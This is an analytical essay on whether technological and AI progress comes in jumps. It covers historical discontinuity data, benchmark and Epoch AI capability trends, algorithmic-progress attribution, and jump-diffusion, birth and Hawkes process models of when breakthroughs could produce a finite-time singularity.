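They first tested the formula on simulated networks in which they had planted a breakthrough that joined two separate fields. The formula ranked it among the top three patents in 96–99% of runs. They acknowledge that this result was partly guaranteed, because the formula is designed to detect the kind of breakthrough they had planted. A harder test used more than 30,000 real patents on magnetic data storage. Historians of the field agree on the importance of three patents for a new kind of disk-reading head, based on an effect called giant magnetoresistance. The formula ranked them 2nd, 5th and 11th.

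The formula can give a high score to a patent that starts a new path as easily as to one where paths converge, so it singles out convergence less cleanly than its description suggests. If *n* paths meet at a patent, it must cite at least *n* predecessors, so its multiplier is below one half. But a patent that starts a new path and cites nothing earlier in its field counts as having one path, so its multiplier is exactly one half.

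The new heads raised storage density from about 3.3 to more than 10 gigabits per square inch. Density was already growing by about 35% a year, so on AI Impacts' measure this was a gain of less than four years. The discovery behind the heads won a Nobel Prize, but the gain would have fallen short of even the ten-year threshold. Density did grow faster from the mid-1990s, so here too the clearest effect was on the growth rate.

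Park and Magee go further and claim that no known study shows a statistically reliable jump in performance. They argue that apparent jumps in fast-moving fields may just reflect missing data between two points. In AI Impacts' own data, two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of over a thousand years each, probably because so few earlier records survive. But missing data can hardly explain the jump to nuclear weapons, since no intermediate explosive ever existed.

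Performance records miss breakthroughs that pay off slowly or occur in fields that are already improving quickly. Patents miss inventions that their makers keep secret, and they identify recent breakthroughs poorly because later inventors haven't had time to cite them.

### Why totals can be smooth when their parts jump

Suppose a field has 100 equally important parts, and each has a 5% chance of doubling its output in a given year. Each part's output stays flat for an average of 20 years before it doubles, but the field grows by about 5% in the first year, give or take 2 percentage points. When the parts are substitutes whose contributions add up, the others dilute a leap in any one part.

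Complements, which are parts that depend on one another, also limit jumps. If one step of a production line can handle 110 units a day and the next can handle 100, tripling the capacity of the slower step raises output only to 110, because the other step becomes the bottleneck. A breakthrough in one component therefore often improves the finished product only slightly, and engineers then work on improving the other components.

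Both arguments are less general than they sound. Averaging doesn't smooth a record, because a record measures only the best case, and most of AI Impacts' measures are records. With complements, progress in one part can also have no effect until another part is good enough, and then take effect all at once. Aeroplanes got faster every year before 1919, but the extra speed didn't help them cross the Atlantic until they had enough range. Grace found it intuitive that technologies with many parts should progress more smoothly, but noted that the study's eight trends in basic physics were not especially jumpy.

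*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind's safety researchers, relies on the assumption that general AI capability will not make large jumps relative to its inputs, such as computing power and research effort. This is weaker than assuming steady progress over time, because the inputs could surge.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, argued about the same question in 2021. Christiano expected large industries to progress fairly smoothly, because many firms compete in them and a slightly worse version of any valuable technology is usually already worth selling. Yudkowsky objected that a smooth curve is easy to find afterwards but may not predict when the important abilities will appear.

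Much of their disagreement depends on where one draws the boundary of the field and how unequal its parts are. In a field with 100 equal parts, a tenfold improvement in one part raises the total by 9%. If that part supplied half of the total, the same improvement would multiply the total by 5.5. Averaging over many inventions also fails to smooth progress when their impact is so heavy-tailed that the largest one rivals all the rest combined, however many there are. A wide boundary therefore makes smooth progress more likely only if no single invention dominates the field.

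### Why a leap on one benchmark can mislead

Scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for AI systems, can leap even when ability grows steadily. A common statistical model gives the chance of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If ability rises by one unit a year and every question has the same difficulty with *a* = 3, scores go from 5% to 95% in two years. With *a* = 1, the same rise takes six years. The apparent leap comes from the test, because its questions all become answerable at about the same time.

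Developers can also train systems for the kind of task in a benchmark, which raises the score more than it raises ability elsewhere. Once systems get nearly everything right, a jump in ability no longer shows in the scores.

The research group Epoch AI tries to get around these problems with its Capabilities Index, which places AI models on one scale using nearly 40 benchmarks. Models approach the maximum score on easy tests while still scoring near zero on hard ones, so combining the tests gives a much longer trend than any single test can. But the scale depends on the statistical model used to build it, so a gain of ten points doesn't necessarily mean the same increase in ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

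### Did reasoning models make AI jump?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They are the best candidate for a recent jump in AI. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the record score rises from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. That is 3.0 points a year. Less than three months later o1-preview scored 135.8. Its gain of 5.8 points was worth 1.9 years of earlier progress, so it arrived about 1.7 years early. The smaller o1-mini scored slightly higher, at 136.6, which makes it about two years early. (Epoch recalculates all scores as it adds data. An older edition has GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1-preview at 135.2, which gives 1.4 years.)

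This is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but the threshold is very hard to reach in such a fast-moving field. Even at 3 points a year, a ten-year jump would have to be about 30 points. The highest score in the September 2026 data, 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, is only 36 points above GPT-4's.

The jump isn't robust either. The uncertainty range for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130, so the earlier trend may have been anything from quite steep to flat. Epoch also fits a line through all the record-setting non-reasoning models up to February 2025. That line rises by about 6 points a year, and o1-preview was only half a year ahead of it. Both September models fall inside the range Epoch calculates for the next model on that line. The first model clearly outside that range was the full version of o1, which scored 142.7 in December.

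The change in slope is much clearer. Since September 2024 the record has risen by 14 points a year, more than twice the rate for non-reasoning models. On the day o1-preview came out, Epoch's line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the older line, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the gap between the new line and an extension of the old one was about 18 points. So roughly a quarter of that gap came from the initial step and the rest from the steeper slope.

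An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with growth of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after. This date may differ from Epoch's current one because of the shape of the fitted curve. If a fit allows the trend to bend but not to jump, the steeper line has to start earlier to account for the jump. Extended backwards, Epoch's two current lines cross in February 2024, before any reasoning model was available.

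Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves by fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicts later data. It uses four measures: the Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, and the research group METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On three of the four measures, two straight lines described the data best, with a one-off jump to the line for reasoning models, which was two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

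One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. It was not the best fit overall, but Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so the data can't determine the growth rate. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and where developers have focused their training. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

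### Where the gains in AI algorithms came from

AI models improve partly because developers use more computing power and partly because better algorithms need less of it for the same result. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed improvements from a small modern model, separately and together, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance.

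Most of the improvements were minor, and they overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but together they produced only a 7.9-fold one. Multiplying the reported benefits of many inventions can therefore greatly exaggerate their combined effect.

Gundlach and colleagues found large gains only when they varied the scale. They compared the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. They then extrapolated this widening gap to the computing budgets of 2023.

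| Source of improvement | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of total gain (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other improvements in the reconstruction | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two innovations thus account for 88% of the reconstructed gains. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and the rest may come from better training data or from many small inventions that the experiments left out. The researchers also extrapolated very far from test models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so small errors in the measured slopes grow large. But the two innovations still accounted for most of the gains when the researchers changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either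 direction.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is more punctuated than smooth, with long periods of refinement between rare design changes, but their figures complicate this. They estimate the Transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 computing budgets. In their reconstruction, efficiency grew by an average factor of 2.1 a year, which would make the Transformer worth about six years of progress. That probably understates the jump, because the average includes the Transformer's contribution. Still, much of the 352-fold gain came after 2017, as developers spent more on computing and the Transformer's advantage grew, so a single breakthrough can look like years of steady progress.

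The choice of baseline matters just as much. A later refinement called mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the model at each step, makes a Transformer about twice as efficient at any scale. A series of ever larger models with this refinement seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but it gains nothing after the initial doubling when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

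Scale also makes the next breakthrough harder to recognize. An algorithm whose advantage grows with computing power may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the algorithm it would replace. Researchers with small budgets could test the Transformer's successor and discard it.

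## What does a jump-diffusion model of technology predict?

The standard jump-diffusion equation comes from finance. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, wanted to describe share prices that sometimes leap. Minor news moves a price slightly all the time, while important news arrives at random moments and can move it a long way at once. With the level of technology, *A*, in place of the share price, the equation is

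d*A*/*A* = *μ* d*t* + *σ* d*W* + (*J* − 1) d*N*

The left side is the proportional change in technology over a very short time, d*t*. The table explains the terms on the right and gives each a value for a worked example.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *μ* d*t* | Steady improvement | 2% a year |
| *σ* d*W* | Small random fluctuations, up or down, with a standard deviation of *σ* over one year | *σ* = 5% |
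| d*N* | 1 if a breakthrough arrives during d*t*, otherwise 0; the chance of a breakthrough is *λ* d*t*, where *λ* is the arrival rate | *λ* = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average |
| *J* − 1 | The proportional gain from a breakthrough that multiplies *A* by *J* | *J* = 2, a gain of 100% |

In the example, a gain of 100% every 20 years adds an average of 5% a year to the 2% of steady improvement. Expected growth is therefore 7% a year, compounded continuously. (Merton writes the drift as total expected growth minus the contribution of the jumps, which here is 7% minus 5%.)

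Most histories grow more slowly than this, because a few with many breakthroughs pull up the average. The average growth of the logarithm of *A* is a better guide to a typical history:

*μ* − *σ*²/2 + *λ* ln *J* = 0.02 − 0.00125 + 0.05 × 0.693 ≈ 5.3% a year

The small subtraction appears because a 5% rise followed by a 5% fall leaves *A* slightly below where it started. The gap between the two averages widens over time. After a century, the expected level is about 1,100 times the starting level, but a typical history with five breakthroughs (the average number) reaches only about 210 times the starting level.

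Over 20 years, the outcome depends mainly on how many breakthroughs happen to arrive.

| Breakthroughs in 20 years | Chance | Typical final level, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 37% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 18% | 5.8 |
| 3 | 6% | 11.6 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 23 or more |

Someone who studies 20 years of data thus has a 37% chance of seeing no breakthrough. Someone who saw none would estimate long-run growth at about 1.9% a year, roughly a third of the true figure. Merton describes a similar trap for investors who sell options and hedge them with shares. They earn slightly more than they should in quiet periods, then lose heavily when the price jumps.

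The example is probably much jumpier than most real technologies. Breakthroughs supply about 65% of its average logarithmic growth. In the trends AI Impacts studied, large robust jumps supplied only 14% of the progress, although that figure leaves out smaller jumps.

### How well does the equation fit technology?

Merton made jumps in share prices unpredictable partly to agree with the theory of efficient markets, in which traders have already acted on any news they could foresee. Technology has no such mechanism. People could have foreseen years ahead that the first missile to cross the Atlantic would be a jump in speed, but this would not have made it arrive earlier. Assuming that the arrival rate of jumps doesn't depend on past progress is convenient for technology, but no similar theory supports it.

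In the equation, growth also returns to the same 2% drift after every breakthrough. But in Grace's historical trends, discontinuities and sharp changes in the rate of progress tended to occur together, which suggests that a more realistic model would let a breakthrough change *μ* as well as *A*.

Like a share price, *A* can fall in this model. With the example's numbers, it does so in about 35% of years without a breakthrough. That is possible if *A* measures output per worker, but a record, such as the highest speed ever flown, cannot fall. For records, it makes more sense to drop the *σ* d*W* term or to allow only upward steps.

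Finally, the model assumes that every breakthrough has the same proportional effect, however advanced the technology already is. A doubling from 1 to 2 is as likely as one from 1,000 to 2,000. The model includes no physical limits, and research never becomes harder. Both assumptions favour continued growth, yet the model still has no singularity.

### Why jumps alone do not cause a singularity

With a constant arrival rate and a fixed distribution of jump sizes, the expected level after *t* years is the starting level multiplied by

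exp[(*μ* + *λ*(E[*J*] − 1))*t*]

where E[*J*] is the average factor by which a breakthrough multiplies technology. Everything in the inner brackets is constant, so expected growth is exponential. More frequent or larger breakthroughs increase the percentage rate, but they do not make it keep rising.

Even very frequent breakthroughs don't produce a singularity in this model. If technology doubled once a month on average, its expected level would grow about 166,000-fold every year but still be finite on every date. Only a finite number of breakthroughs occur in any finite period, and a finite number of finite jumps cannot add up to infinity.

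Merton assumes that jump sizes have an upper limit. Without one, the expected level of technology can become infinite immediately. This happens, for example, if the chance of a breakthrough multiplying technology by more than *x* is 1/*x*, because extremely rare jumps are then so large that the average jump is infinite. Every individual history still stays finite, so this is not a singularity.

Breakthroughs can produce runaway growth only if they become more frequent or larger as technology improves. A singularity doesn't require jumps, since David Roodman's model of world output can reach one through feedback and continuous random fluctuations alone.

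### Research as the source of breakthroughs

Merton's equation takes the arrival rate as given, but in a growth model that the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published in 1992, research effort determines it. In the simplest version, each researcher has a small, constant chance of producing an innovation, and each innovation multiplies productivity by the same factor. If 1,000 researchers each have a 1-in-20,000 chance a year, an innovation arrives every 20 years on average. Doubling the number of researchers halves the average wait and doubles the average growth of the logarithm of productivity.

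Firms pay for research because a successful innovator earns monopoly profits until the next innovation makes its product obsolete. If the profit is *π* a year and the interest rate is *r*, the innovation is worth *π*/(*r* + arrival rate). At 5% interest, that is ten years' profit if innovations arrive every 20 years, but only four years' profit if they arrive every five. Faster progress therefore weakens the incentive to fund research, because innovators expect to be replaced sooner.

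In the model's steady state, people earn as much from research as from ordinary production. If the workforce is fixed, innovations then arrive at a constant average rate, so average growth is exponential, as in Merton's equation. The economist Charles Jones raised the main objection to this mechanism in 1995, when he pointed out that the number of researchers in rich countries had multiplied since the Second World War without any matching rise in economic growth. Either innovations were becoming harder to find, or each one was having a smaller effect on the whole economy.

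### Waiting for the next jump

Breakthroughs also affect when firms invest. A firm that builds a factory today may regret it if an innovation halves the cost next year. *Quasi-analytical solution of an investment problem with decreasing investment cost* (Nunes, Oliveira and Pimentel, 2019) models a firm that can invest only once and cannot undo the decision. The price of its product fluctuates continuously. Innovations arrive at a constant average rate, and each reduces the cost of investing by the same percentage.

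When revenue is steady and only one innovation is still to come, their formula compares what the plant would earn in a year with what the firm would save by waiting a year. Suppose a plant costs $100 million, the interest rate is 5%, and the innovation would cut the cost by 30%. If such innovations take five years to arrive on average, the chance of one in any year is about 0.2. By waiting a year, the firm saves $5 million in interest and an expected 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million in building costs. It should build now only if the plant would earn at least $11 million a year, compared with $5 million if no innovation were expected.

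Now suppose the plant would earn $8 million a year. If the innovation takes 20 years to arrive on average, the firm should build at once, because it needs only $6.5 million in annual revenue. If the average wait is five years or one year, the firm should hold off until the innovation comes, but with a one-year average it will probably build much sooner. More frequent innovations can therefore delay investment or bring it forward, and Nunes and colleagues find both effects in their fuller model.

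That model has no known exact solution, because a firm can reach the point of investing in two ways. The price may rise gradually until the plant is worth building, or an innovation may suddenly make the plant cheap enough. Nunes and colleagues cap the number of innovations, solve the capped problem, and prove that its solution approaches the true one as the cap rises. Because an innovation can trigger investment suddenly, investment can come in bursts even when prices change smoothly. If many firms are waiting for the same innovation, they may all build as soon as it arrives.

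Teffahi (2012), in *On the Technology Adoption with the Double Exponential Jump Diffusion Process*, models technology itself as a jump-diffusion process, as Merton's equation does above, to study when a firm should adopt the next generation. It finds that firms wait longer when progress is more volatile. In its numerical example, raising the volatility *σ* from 20% to 50% more than doubles the level of technology at which the firm adopts, from about 203 to 467. The paper is an early draft and doesn't estimate its parameters from real technologies, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

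In both models, innovations arrive at the same rate whatever the firms decide, so waiting delays the use of new technology but not its invention. Waiting could do more harm if sales paid for research, because firms holding out for the next breakthrough would be withholding the money needed to produce it.

### Breakthroughs and backlashes in AGI

*Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) applies this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or surpass humans at most kinds of mental work. It adds backlashes, sudden losses in the value of AI research. The paper's examples include a critical British government report in 1973 and the failure of hundreds of AI firms after the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. In Merton's equation, a backlash is a jump with *J* below 1.

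A firm in the model spends a constant amount on research and earns nothing until it launches its AGI. The profit it could earn by launching changes only through jumps, which may be technical breakthroughs, new regulations or changes in public opinion. After the launch, a second jump process changes the firm's actual profit. The firm launches when the expected value of doing so exceeds the value of waiting.

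How long the firm waits depends on the balance between breakthroughs and backlashes. For a fixed profit target, and with all sizes on a logarithmic scale, the average wait is

(distance to the target + average size of a breakthrough) / average net gain per year

The second term appears because the breakthrough that finally reaches the target usually overshoots it. Suppose shocks arrive every two years on average, and 60% of them are breakthroughs, which raise the logarithm of profit by 0.5 on average. The rest are backlashes, which lower it by the same average amount. A tenfold increase in profit then takes 56 years on average. If only 55% of the shocks are breakthroughs, it takes 112 years. At 50%, the average wait is infinite. A small change in the proportion of backlashes can therefore matter more than a large change in research effort.

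Gries and Naudé find that more frequent or larger jumps generally have ambiguous effects, but can bring the launch forward if breakthroughs sufficiently outweigh backlashes. Their proofs contain a sign error. Their formula for the expected wait implies that a higher profit threshold always takes longer to reach, but they write its derivative with a minus where there should be a plus, and their conditions for an earlier launch require a higher threshold to shorten the wait. With the sign corrected, more frequent jumps before the launch still have opposing effects. They can bring any given profit sooner, but they can also make waiting more valuable, so that the firm holds out for a higher profit.

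A second problem is that the model's launch threshold rises with what the firm has already spent on research. That money is gone whether the firm launches or waits, so it should not affect the choice. The model in effect treats past research costs as if they were due at launch, which makes a long project look harder to finish than it is.

Gries and Naudé conclude that AGI would take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs, and that a government or a very large company such as Google or Alibaba would be the most likely developer. They think this might make an unsafe race easier to prevent, because fewer developers would have to cooperate. Their conclusion may be right, but the model doesn't establish it, because the paper gives no estimates of the research costs, profits or jump sizes that determine whether AGI is too expensive. The model also leaves out the revenue that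 AI companies earn by selling imperfect systems while they develop better ones.

### Counting the insights needed for AGI

The Median Group, a small research organisation, used a simpler model to forecast AGI. It assumed that AI progress depends on accumulating fundamental insights, which improve what AI can do without using more resources, and that AGI arrives when researchers have found enough of them. These insights correspond to the jumps in Merton's model, and the diffusion part is left out.

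According to Epoch AI, the group listed historical discoveries it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, the older language-model design that the Transformer replaced. It fitted a straight line to the number of discoveries since 1945 and assumed the pace would continue. It then assigned probabilities to the share of the necessary insights researchers had already found, and converted those probabilities into dates.

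Under the model, AGI had a 4% chance of arriving by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median arrival date after 3000. These figures are now only of historical interest. Even when Epoch AI reviewed the model alongside forecasts from 2022, its staff gave the model 3% of their total weight across five forecasting models.

One weak point is the list of insights, because the forecast depends on how far back the list goes. According to the forum post *More Insight Timelines*, the Median Group's 2018 version went back to China's Han dynasty. Splitting every insight in two would make little difference, because it would double the number found, the number needed and the yearly pace. But including ancient insights lengthens the forecast, because they add to the number found, and so to the estimated number needed, without adding to the modern pace. Suppose researchers have found 100 insights,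 30 of them before 1945, and now find two a year. If the best guess is that they are halfway to AGI, they need another 100 insights, which will take 50 years. If the list starts in 1945, they need only another 70, which will take 35 years.

Insights also differ greatly in importance. The Transformer was the source of most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, but a simple count gives it the same weight as a much smaller discovery. Weighting the insights would help, though a list made in 2018 could not have weighted the Transformer correctly, because much of its advantage appeared only later, at larger scale.

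The number of insights still needed is an even bigger problem, because past discoveries contain almost no information about it. The group could express this uncertainty with a Pareto distribution, which leaves a substantial chance that the total is very large. In the simplest version, the chance that AGI needs more than *N* insights is (*n*/*N*)^*a*, where *n* is the number already found and *a* controls how quickly the chance falls as *N* grows. With 100 insights found so far and two more each year, the forecast changes as follows.

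| Value of *a* | Median number of insights needed in total | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 years |
| 0.5 | 400 | 150 years |
| 0.2 | 3,200 | 1,550 years |

These values are illustrative, not the Median Group's own, but they show how a median far in the future can come almost entirely from an assumption. The randomness of discovery matters far less. If researchers knew they needed exactly 100 more insights and found them at random at an average of two a year, the wait would be 50 years, give or take about five.

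The constant pace is doubtful too. Epoch AI notes that discovery could slow down if researchers have already found the easiest insights, or speed up with greater investment in research. More computing power might also replace some of the missing insights, which would put the goal closer than the model suggests.

Some newer forecasts instead start from measurements of what AI can do. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that uses METR's time horizons for coding to estimate when AI will be so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This approach assumes that a trend in coding tests will continue and that the tests reflect real work. But forecasters can check it against new measurements every few months, which they can't do for estimates of how many insights are still missing.

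## When would a series of breakthroughs run to infinity in a finite time?

In the jump-diffusion model, breakthroughs arrive at a constant average rate, so their number is finite at any date. That can change if the arrival rate depends on how many breakthroughs have already happened. Mathematicians call such a model a pure birth process, because they often use it for populations, where more members usually means more births.

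Let λₙ be the arrival rate after *n* breakthroughs. The wait for the next one is random and lasts 1/λₙ years on average. Berestycki (2020), in *Part B Applied Probability*, proves that infinitely many breakthroughs occur in a finite time exactly when the sum

1/λ₀ + 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + …

is finite. Probability theorists call this an explosion. It is much stricter than explosive growth, which only needs a rising percentage rate.

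### Why the average waits decide

The sum of the average waits is the average time until all the waits are over. If that average is finite, the chance that the waits go on forever is zero, because even a tiny chance of an infinite total would make the average infinite.

The reverse is harder to prove. An infinite average doesn't guarantee an infinite total, just as unlimited jump sizes can give technology an infinite expected level while every individual history stays finite. Berestycki gets around this by looking at e^(−*T*), where *T* is the total of all the waits. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if *T* is infinite. For a single wait with rate λₙ, the average of the same expression is 1/(1 + 1/λₙ). The waits are independent, so the averages multiply:

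E[e^(−*T*)] = 1 / [(1 + 1/λ₀)(1 + 1/λ₁)(1 + 1/λ₂) …]

The product in the square brackets is infinite exactly when the sum of 1/λₙ is infinite, which Samy T. justifies in *Continuous Markov chains* by taking logarithms. When the sum is infinite, the average of e^(−*T*) is zero, so *T* is infinite with probability 1.

A birth process therefore always has either a 0 or a 1 probability of exploding, so luck can change the date of the singularity but not whether it happens.

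### Rates that rise at different speeds

Suppose the rate starts at 0.1 a year, so that the first breakthrough takes ten years on average. If every breakthrough adds another 0.1, the average waits add up to 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) years, which has no limit, so the series does not run to infinity in a finite time. Berestycki shows that the average size of a population with this kind of birth rate grows exponentially. Here the average is 147 breakthroughs after 50 years and about 22,000 after a century.

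If the rate instead rises with the square of the count, from 0.1 to 0.4 to 0.9 per year, the average waits add up to 10 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 10π²/6, or about 16.4 years. If each breakthrough raises the rate by 10%, each average wait is the previous one divided by 1.1, and they add up to 10 / (1 − 1/1.1) = 110 years.

| Arrival rate after *n* breakthroughs | Average years to 5 breakthroughs | To 10 | To 50 | To infinitely many |
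|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.1 | 50 | 100 | 500 | never |
| Linear: 0.1 × (*n* + 1) | 23 | 29 | 45 | never |
| Squared: 0.1 × (*n* + 1)² | 14.6 | 15.5 | 16.3 | 16.4 |
| 10% more each time: 0.1 × 1.1ⁿ | 42 | 68 | 109 | 110 |

A process that reaches infinity in a finite time can be slower, for most of its history, than one that doesn't. The linear process reaches its 50th breakthrough 64 years before the 10% process does. By year 110, when the 10% process reaches infinity on average, the linear process has produced about 60,000 breakthroughs on average, which most people would call runaway progress even though it has no singularity.

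If the rate of breakthroughs rises in proportion to the number so far raised to any power above 1, the series runs to infinity in a finite time. With a power of 1.01, however, the expected end is about a thousand years away.

### When research gets harder

A breakthrough can make researchers more powerful but leave them with harder problems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that AI research has already used up some of its easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. In its model, AI progress runs away only if the returns to research outweigh this rising difficulty.

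A birth process can also account for breakthroughs getting harder. If each breakthrough raises research power by 10% but makes the next one 15% harder, it multiplies the arrival rate by 1.10/1.15, or about 0.957, so each average wait is 4.5% longer than the last. If the first wait averages 10 years, 50 breakthroughs take about 1,800 years on average, and the next takes another 92. Research power grows to 117 times its starting level after 50 breakthroughs, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

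The table keeps the 10% gain in research power and varies the difficulty.

| Extra difficulty per breakthrough | Change in each average wait | Average years to 10 breakthroughs | To infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% shorter | 68 | 110 |
| 5% | 4.5% shorter | 82 | 220 |
| 9% | 0.9% shorter | 96 | 1,100 |
| 10% | none | 100 | never |
| 15% | 4.5% longer | 123 | never |

The process has a singularity if difficulty rises by 9% but not if it rises by 10%, and we could not tell which was happening from ten breakthroughs. The average total time for the ten differs by only four years between the two cases, while chance typically shifts the total by about 30 years.

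### Breakthroughs that trigger other breakthroughs

In a birth process, each breakthrough changes the arrival rate permanently. A Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in 1971, describes events whose influence fades. According to Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, seismologists adopted it early, because earthquakes trigger aftershocks. Its arrival rate at time *t* is

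λ + the sum of *μ*(*t* − *T*ᵢ) over all past events

where λ is a constant outside rate, *T*ᵢ is the date of a past event, and the function *μ* gives the boost that remains from it. For technology, the outside rate would cover breakthroughs that owe nothing to recent ones. The boosts would cover follow-ups, such as the record-breaking superconductor of 1987, which came a year after a related ceramic.

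The branching ratio is the average number of breakthroughs that each breakthrough directly triggers. If it is 0.8, an outside breakthrough triggers 0.8 others on average, those trigger 0.64, and so on. The whole family averages 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 breakthroughs, so the long-run rate is five times the outside rate. At a ratio of 0.9, it is ten times. Triggering can therefore make breakthroughs much more common without making them accelerate forever.

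Above 1, each generation is larger than the last on average. Laub and colleagues say that keeping the ratio below 1 eases the worry about an infinite number of arrivals by a finite date, but that condition is stricter than necessary. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, shows that a ratio above 1 normally gives exponential growth, with a finite count on every date. If boosts fade exponentially over a typical time *τ*, and *η* is the branching ratio, the average arrival rate after *t* years is

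λ × (*η*e^((*η* − 1)*t*/*τ*) − 1) / (*η* − 1)

For *η* = 1, it is λ × (1 + *t*/*τ*). The table uses an outside rate of 0.1 a year and boosts that typically last five years.

| Branching ratio | Breakthroughs a year after 50 years | After 100 years | Long-run pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.49 | Levels off at 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | Rises in a straight line |
| 1.2 | 3.9 | 32 | Rises by about 4% a year |

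The number of breakthroughs stays finite because each generation needs time to produce the next. Sornette proves that one outside breakthrough has, on average, at most (*ηT*/*τ*)^*k* / *k*! descendants in generation *k* within *T* years. For a fixed *T*, *k*! eventually grows faster than the numerator, so very late generations contribute almost nothing. The average total across all generations is at most e^(*ηT*/*τ*), which is finite.

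### Adding to the rate or multiplying it

This result depends on the boosts adding together. *Generalized Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (2020) cites a broad condition under which such processes cannot explode if the total boost from one event is finite, even if it is 1 or more. As an exception, Sornette notes that a true finite-time singularity is possible when a few events trigger so many others that the average number triggered is infinite.

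Explosions are also possible when the rate responds more than proportionally to past events, and *Nonlinear Hawkes Processes* (2013) gives a test for when they occur. In a loglinear process, boosts multiply instead of adding, and *Loglinear Hawkes processes* (2025) proves that such a process can explode with positive probability. Likewise, when boosts are permanent, adding 0.1 to the rate after each breakthrough (the linear birth process) gives no end date, but multiplying the rate by 1.1 (the 10% birth process) does.

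A breakthrough can add to the rate of invention by opening up a few new projects, or multiply it by making every researcher more productive. Better computers plausibly do both, and a growing stock of inventions to combine might also raise the rate faster than linearly. A singularity requires the multiplying effect to outweigh the difficulty of making further breakthroughs indefinitely, which is a much stronger condition than breakthroughs leading to other breakthroughs.

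Historical records are poor evidence on the branching ratio. In one of Sornette's simulated histories, the true ratio was 1.10, but three estimates from short stretches of growth were 1.41, 1.21 and 1.32. The error can also go the other way. When Sornette fitted a constant ratio to simulated records with a temporary burst at 1.35 within a quiet period at 0.65, the typical estimate was 0.96, so a record with a runaway phase would look like a stable process with strong triggering.

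Grace's list of ten large robust jumps is far too short for this kind of analysis. Even if historians knew which breakthrough had triggered which, they would typically need about 80 breakthroughs to distinguish a ratio of 1.2 from 1 at the 5% significance level. In practice, they would also have to separate triggering from outside causes, such as wartime funding for many unrelated projects at once.

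### Infinitely many breakthroughs, limited capability

An infinite number of breakthroughs can add up to a modest improvement. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that an AI system might improve itself infinitely often yet never more than double its intelligence, if each gain is half the one before. This holds if the first gain is half the starting level, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

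*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replies that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum, as do the average waits in the linear process.

Ord combines the conditions on waits and gains in a theorem about feedback loops that improve a technology in separate steps. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when the waits have a finite total and the gains have an infinite one. Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and every step multiplies capability *A* by 2^*A*, but capability never reaches infinity at a finite date because the waits have an infinite total. In the second, the *n*th wait is 1/*n*^1.01 and the *n*th gain is only 1/*n*, yet capability does reach infinity at a finite date because both conditions hold.

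Only the loop with the tiny gains has a singularity, because only its waits add up to a finite time. But the loop without a singularity would be far more dramatic to live through. If both start at *A* = 1 and time is measured in years, the loop without a singularity goes from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years. The loop with a singularity needs about 25 years and a trillion steps to gain 28 units, and it reaches infinity only after about 101 years.

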